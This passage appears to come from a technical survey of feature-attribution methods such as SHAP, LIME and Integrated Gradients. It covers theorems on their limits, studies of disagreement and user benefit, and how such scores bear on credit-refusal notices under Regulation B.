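| D: $0.9 - 0.125x_1 + 1.125\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.8)$ | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | rises |

A, B and C have the same score but respond to a rise in $x_1$ in three different ways. D computes the same output as A whenever $x_1$ is above 0.8, but its score is 0.

The general proof uses the same trick. It starts with any behaviour within a small distance of the input and attaches a straight line outside that neighbourhood. Changing the line's slope changes the average output over the baseline, and therefore the score, without changing the behaviour near the input. A suitable choice of slope therefore gives any desired score. The proof assumes that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood and that the class of possible models contains these functions, which is true of ReLU networks of moderate size.

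Now suppose that a user has a rule for deciding from the scores which of two behaviours a network has. Call the rule's worst-case chance of being right its specificity when the first behaviour holds, and its sensitivity when the second does. The theorem is that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, so no rule based on the scores alone can guarantee a better result than guessing. The gradient does better on this task if the changes are small enough. Its values in the table are 1, −1, 0 and 1, which match the last column.

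This is a worst-case result, and a user often has information beyond the score. For example, if a lender builds a network whose output can never fall as $x_1$ rises, B and D are impossible, but C is still possible. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages. For random curves of the form $ax^n - x$, and a suitable baseline with an average of zero, the sign of the score differs from the sign of the slope at $x = 1$ more than a quarter of the time.

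Experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten trained networks for each, tested whether relevance scores can answer two questions about a feature. The first was whether raising the feature increases the output more than lowering it, within a tenth of the feature's range. The second was whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method performed about as well as guessing.

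The experiments are weaker evidence than the theorem because the rule for the first task ignores useful information. It treats a larger score as a sign that raising the feature helps. In a linear model with a positive weight, the Shapley value is negative whenever the feature is below its average, so the rule can be wrong even though anyone who knows the average could work out the slope from the score. This may be why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average. The theorem doesn't have this weakness, since it also covers rules that use the input and the baseline.

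### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the network on inputs that help answer it. For instance, to find out whether small changes to a feature matter, a program can try random small changes and report any that alter the output. Every effect it reports is real, and its chance of missing an effect falls with each change it tries, provided that there is a known limit on how fast the output can change.

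Testing whether a group of features affects the output is difficult for large groups because the number of network runs required grows exponentially with the number of features. In one example, ten pixels contain a watermark, and the test is whether changing them by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. Detecting such an effect with over 90% probability takes roughly 20,000 runs, compared with five for a single pixel. Replacing the whole watermark at once takes only one run, but it tests only that replacement.

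To answer a question about one feature, changing that feature and rerunning the classifier seems clearly better than inferring the answer from a score. Range relevance and ceteris-paribus profiles do this while holding the other features fixed. Scores remain useful for deciding which of many features to test first.

### Rankings when features can replace each other

Another problem is that retraining can produce an equally good model that ranks two features in the opposite order. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when this happens, no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete, the three properties they want. A faithful ranking follows the model's importance scores, a stable ranking is the same for every equally good model, and a complete ranking, in this sense, only has to rank every pair of features.

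The two-input data from the first section illustrate the proof. A network that outputs $x_1$ and a network that outputs $x_2$ both classify the data perfectly. Each depends on only one input, so any fixed ranking of the two inputs is wrong for one of the networks. Caraker and colleagues argue that strong correlation between features makes such reversals in ranking unavoidable in ordinary training, and report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging the scores over at least 25 trained models and reporting a tie where two features can't be separated.

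The theorem's assumptions exclude uncorrelated features, training that always produces the same model, and training with a built-in preference for one feature. They also exclude cases where one feature affects the label so much more than the other that all good models rank the two the same way. It is unclear how large the difference must be, because two simulations in the paper conflict. With a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between the two effects, rankings flip 48% of the time in one simulation and never in the other.

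The theorem concerns importance over a whole dataset, and stability matters only to someone who wants a conclusion about all good models. A user explaining one prediction by one fixed network can have a ranking that is both faithful and complete. The theorem also isn't a stronger version of the one by Bilodeau and colleagues. Caraker and colleagues describe that theorem as proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but Shapley values have both properties.

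Equally good models sometimes have the same most relevant feature for a prediction. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared 27 models of wine quality from two model families. LIME gave them the same top feature for practically every test input. With SHAP, the models' top features differed in 10% to 12% of cases on the two datasets tested. LIME itself may have caused the near-perfect agreement, because its linear fits tend to pick out the same dominant feature and hide differences between models.

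### How often methods disagree

Most research on disagreement compares different methods on the same model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) started this line of work in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* by interviewing 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all of them thought the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and the signs of their scores.

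Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. They compared six methods on four datasets and found these patterns:

- On COMPAS, a table of criminal defendants with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple inputs to a neural network.
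- On news articles, most pairs placed fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same positions.
- On photographs divided into regions, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90.
- On individual pixels of photographs, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001.

Some of these measures are hard to interpret because rankings can agree by chance. Two random rankings of seven features share 71% of their top five on average, so high feature agreement on COMPAS, which has seven features, means little. Much of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On tabular data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two groups disagreed with each other. The first group measures a rate of change and the second a contribution to the output, so there is no reason to expect the same ranking.

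*GRANITE* (2026) makes this point more generally. When two explanations concern the same model behaviour and the same kind of feature influence, it attributes any remaining disagreement to how they replace absent features or treat interactions. It then looks for regions of the input space where explanations agree, and the OR network has such a region. If the baseline is (0.85, 0.5, 0), $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$ in every mixture of the baseline and the input, so the output is always $x_1$. Occlusion, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients then all give (0.05, 0, 0).

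Newer studies have measured how much the results of a single method disagree. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) repeated SHAP on the same predictions and found that the scores barely changed by ordinary distance measures, but the feature rankings often did. For a transformer trained on tabular data, the feature that most often ranked first did so in 96% to 97% of runs on the German Credit and Diabetes datasets. On Give Me Some Credit, another lending dataset, it ranked first in only 70% of runs when the background data was chosen randomly, and in 80% when it was chosen by a better method. A lender who ran SHAP twice on the same prediction could therefore report a different main reason each time.

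Changes in how the data encode a feature also affect relevance scores, though apparently less. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) replaced exact numbers with bins and found that the top features never changed. With three bins of equal width, a typical SHAP explanation shifted by about 5% of its total relevance, enough to reorder features in the middle of the ranking. With five or more bins, LIME explanations shifted no more than they did between two runs on the same data.

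Data scientists have no standard way to choose between conflicting explanations. When Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations of a COMPAS prediction and asked which they would rely on, participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it. In 86% of responses about how they resolve disagreements, people described an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

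Sarpong and Commey suggest a better procedure, which starts by checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same features. The next step is to compare the methods' baselines and value functions, and to measure each method's approximation error against a longer run. The methods really disagree only if all of these match. A vote among methods is a poor substitute for these checks because several methods can miss the same feature, as gradient × input and Integrated Gradients do with $x_1$ in the AND network.

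### Whether scores help people

Scores might still help people with a practical task. In an encouraging early experiment with LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterward, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment had no control group, so part of the change may come from looking at the pictures twice. Reliance on snow is also an unusually easy fault to recognize.

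Later evidence is mixed. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive texts. One group saw words highlighted by LIME, another saw two similar texts, and a third saw words highlighted at random. All three groups made reliably better decisions. So a study that compares LIME only with no explanation can show a benefit that doesn't depend on the accuracy of the scores. Random highlights may help by making people read more carefully.

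The reanalysis also found that tasks differ greatly in how much an explanation can add to what people manage without one. This may partly explain why, as Fel reported, attributions helped users find biases in simple settings but not in complex ones. The reanalysis recommends testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply what they lack.

Researchers have to vary an explanation's accuracy to find out whether it matters. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) does this with artificial time series and measures how well participants predict the model's output. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) uses a bicycle-demand model with known weak spots, created by removing part of the training data. Participants see plots of feature contributions, and the study separately measures their own forecasts, understanding of the model and ability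 to locate its errors. Measuring these separately makes sense because someone can understand what a model does without noticing where it is wrong.

In interviews with 20 undergraduates, *CoAX* (2026) found that one common strategy for using signed attribution scores was to add them up. This works for explaining the current output if the method is complete, but it fails for occlusion, whose scores need not add up to the output.

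A user also cannot reliably predict the output after a change to the input by adding or subtracting scores. In the OR network, the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.4, 0) and the output is 0.9. Subtracting 0.5 to predict the output without $x_1$ gives 0.4, which would be class 0, but the real output is 0.8 and the class stays the same. Showing the output after a few removals next to the scores would prevent this mistake and takes only a few runs of the network.

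### Notices of credit refusal

Credit is a good test of what relevance scores can support because American lenders that refuse an applicant must give the principal reasons, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B. Shanklin and colleagues report that the official interpretation requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must include every principal reason, but it doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant.

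The official interpretation doesn't prescribe one method. In one of its examples, the creditor picks the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, and in another, the creditor uses the average of all applicants. In 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the responsible regulator, withdrew its guidance on applying the requirement to complex algorithms, and in 2026 it changed other parts of Regulation B. Neither step removed the duty to give accurate reasons.

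Nair and colleagues, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed a way to choose the reasons with Shapley values, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Shanklin and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant can understand, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Take the log-odds of default as the output and compute each factor's single-baseline Shapley value, with the reference profile as the baseline.
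4. Put the factors with the largest values in the notice.

Shanklin and colleagues asked which of these choices the legal setting justifies. The legal setting supports using an approved profile as the reference, since the notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it. It also favours a profile close to the approval threshold, because one aim of the law is to show applicants where they fell short. The procedure allows such a profile, but the bank's researchers illustrate the procedure with a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature. With that reference, an applicant could receive a reason that distinguishes them from excellent borrowers but not from those who just qualified.

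Dividing an interaction's effect equally among the features involved is much less justified in this setting. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other features.

| Factor | Shapley value | Drop in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
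|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. If the log-odds had to fall by 3.5 for approval, correcting either listed factor alone would not be enough, but correcting either unlisted factor would. If the record of credit use contained an error, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

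Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone fails for the opposite kind of interaction. If the model applies a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so both get zero, as in the OR network. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice of ranking open. It would be reasonable to compute both rankings and, where they differ, look for the smallest set of corrections that would have led to approval. That set is directly relevant to what the applicant could do, though it may include things nobody can change quickly, such as the length of a credit history.

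Caraker and colleagues also use credit notices as an example. Income and the ratio of debt to income are often highly correlated, so one trained model may rank income first while an equally good one ranks the ratio first. They recommend averaging over 25 models and reporting income and the ratio as joint reasons. This would make notices more consistent, but it seems a poor fit for a rule that requires lenders to report the factors actually scored. If the lender used one model, and that model relied on income, then income is the accurate reason, regardless of how the other 24 models would have ranked it. Averaging suits a lender that wants to know whether its choice of model was arbitrary.

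### What to report with a score

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. It covers the model and its output, the features, the baseline, the value function, the sampling design or path, the axioms satisfied, the approximation error, a randomisation check, measures of faithfulness and stability, and known weaknesses. The checklist is for additive scores, so it has no entry for the domain, which is required for ranges and guaranteed feature sets.

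The table condenses these items and adds the domain. The last column fills it in for the Shapley values of the OR network.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The exact model, the input, and whether the score explains a logit, a probability, a margin or a label | OR network's only output, 0.9 at (0.9, 0.8, 0.4) |
| Features | What counts as one feature, and any grouping, clipping or removal of signs before display | Three separate features, signed scores |
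| Baseline | The reference input or data, and how the method fills in absent features | Single baseline, (0, 0, 0) |
| Domain | How far each feature may move, and whether the others stay fixed | [0, 1] for claims about the class; the Shapley values use only the input and baseline values |
| Method settings | Number of samples or steps, the path or propagation rules, random seeds and software version | All eight subsets, no sampling |
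| Error | Variation between runs, a confidence interval or guaranteed bounds | None, since the values (0.5, 0.4, 0) are exact |
| Tests | Every test run, including failures, with the replacement values used | Setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the output by 0.1; setting $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0 lowers it by 0.9 |
| Conclusion | The claim that the scores and tests support, and obvious claims that they don't | $x_1$ and $x_2$ together account for the output, but changing either alone can't change the class |
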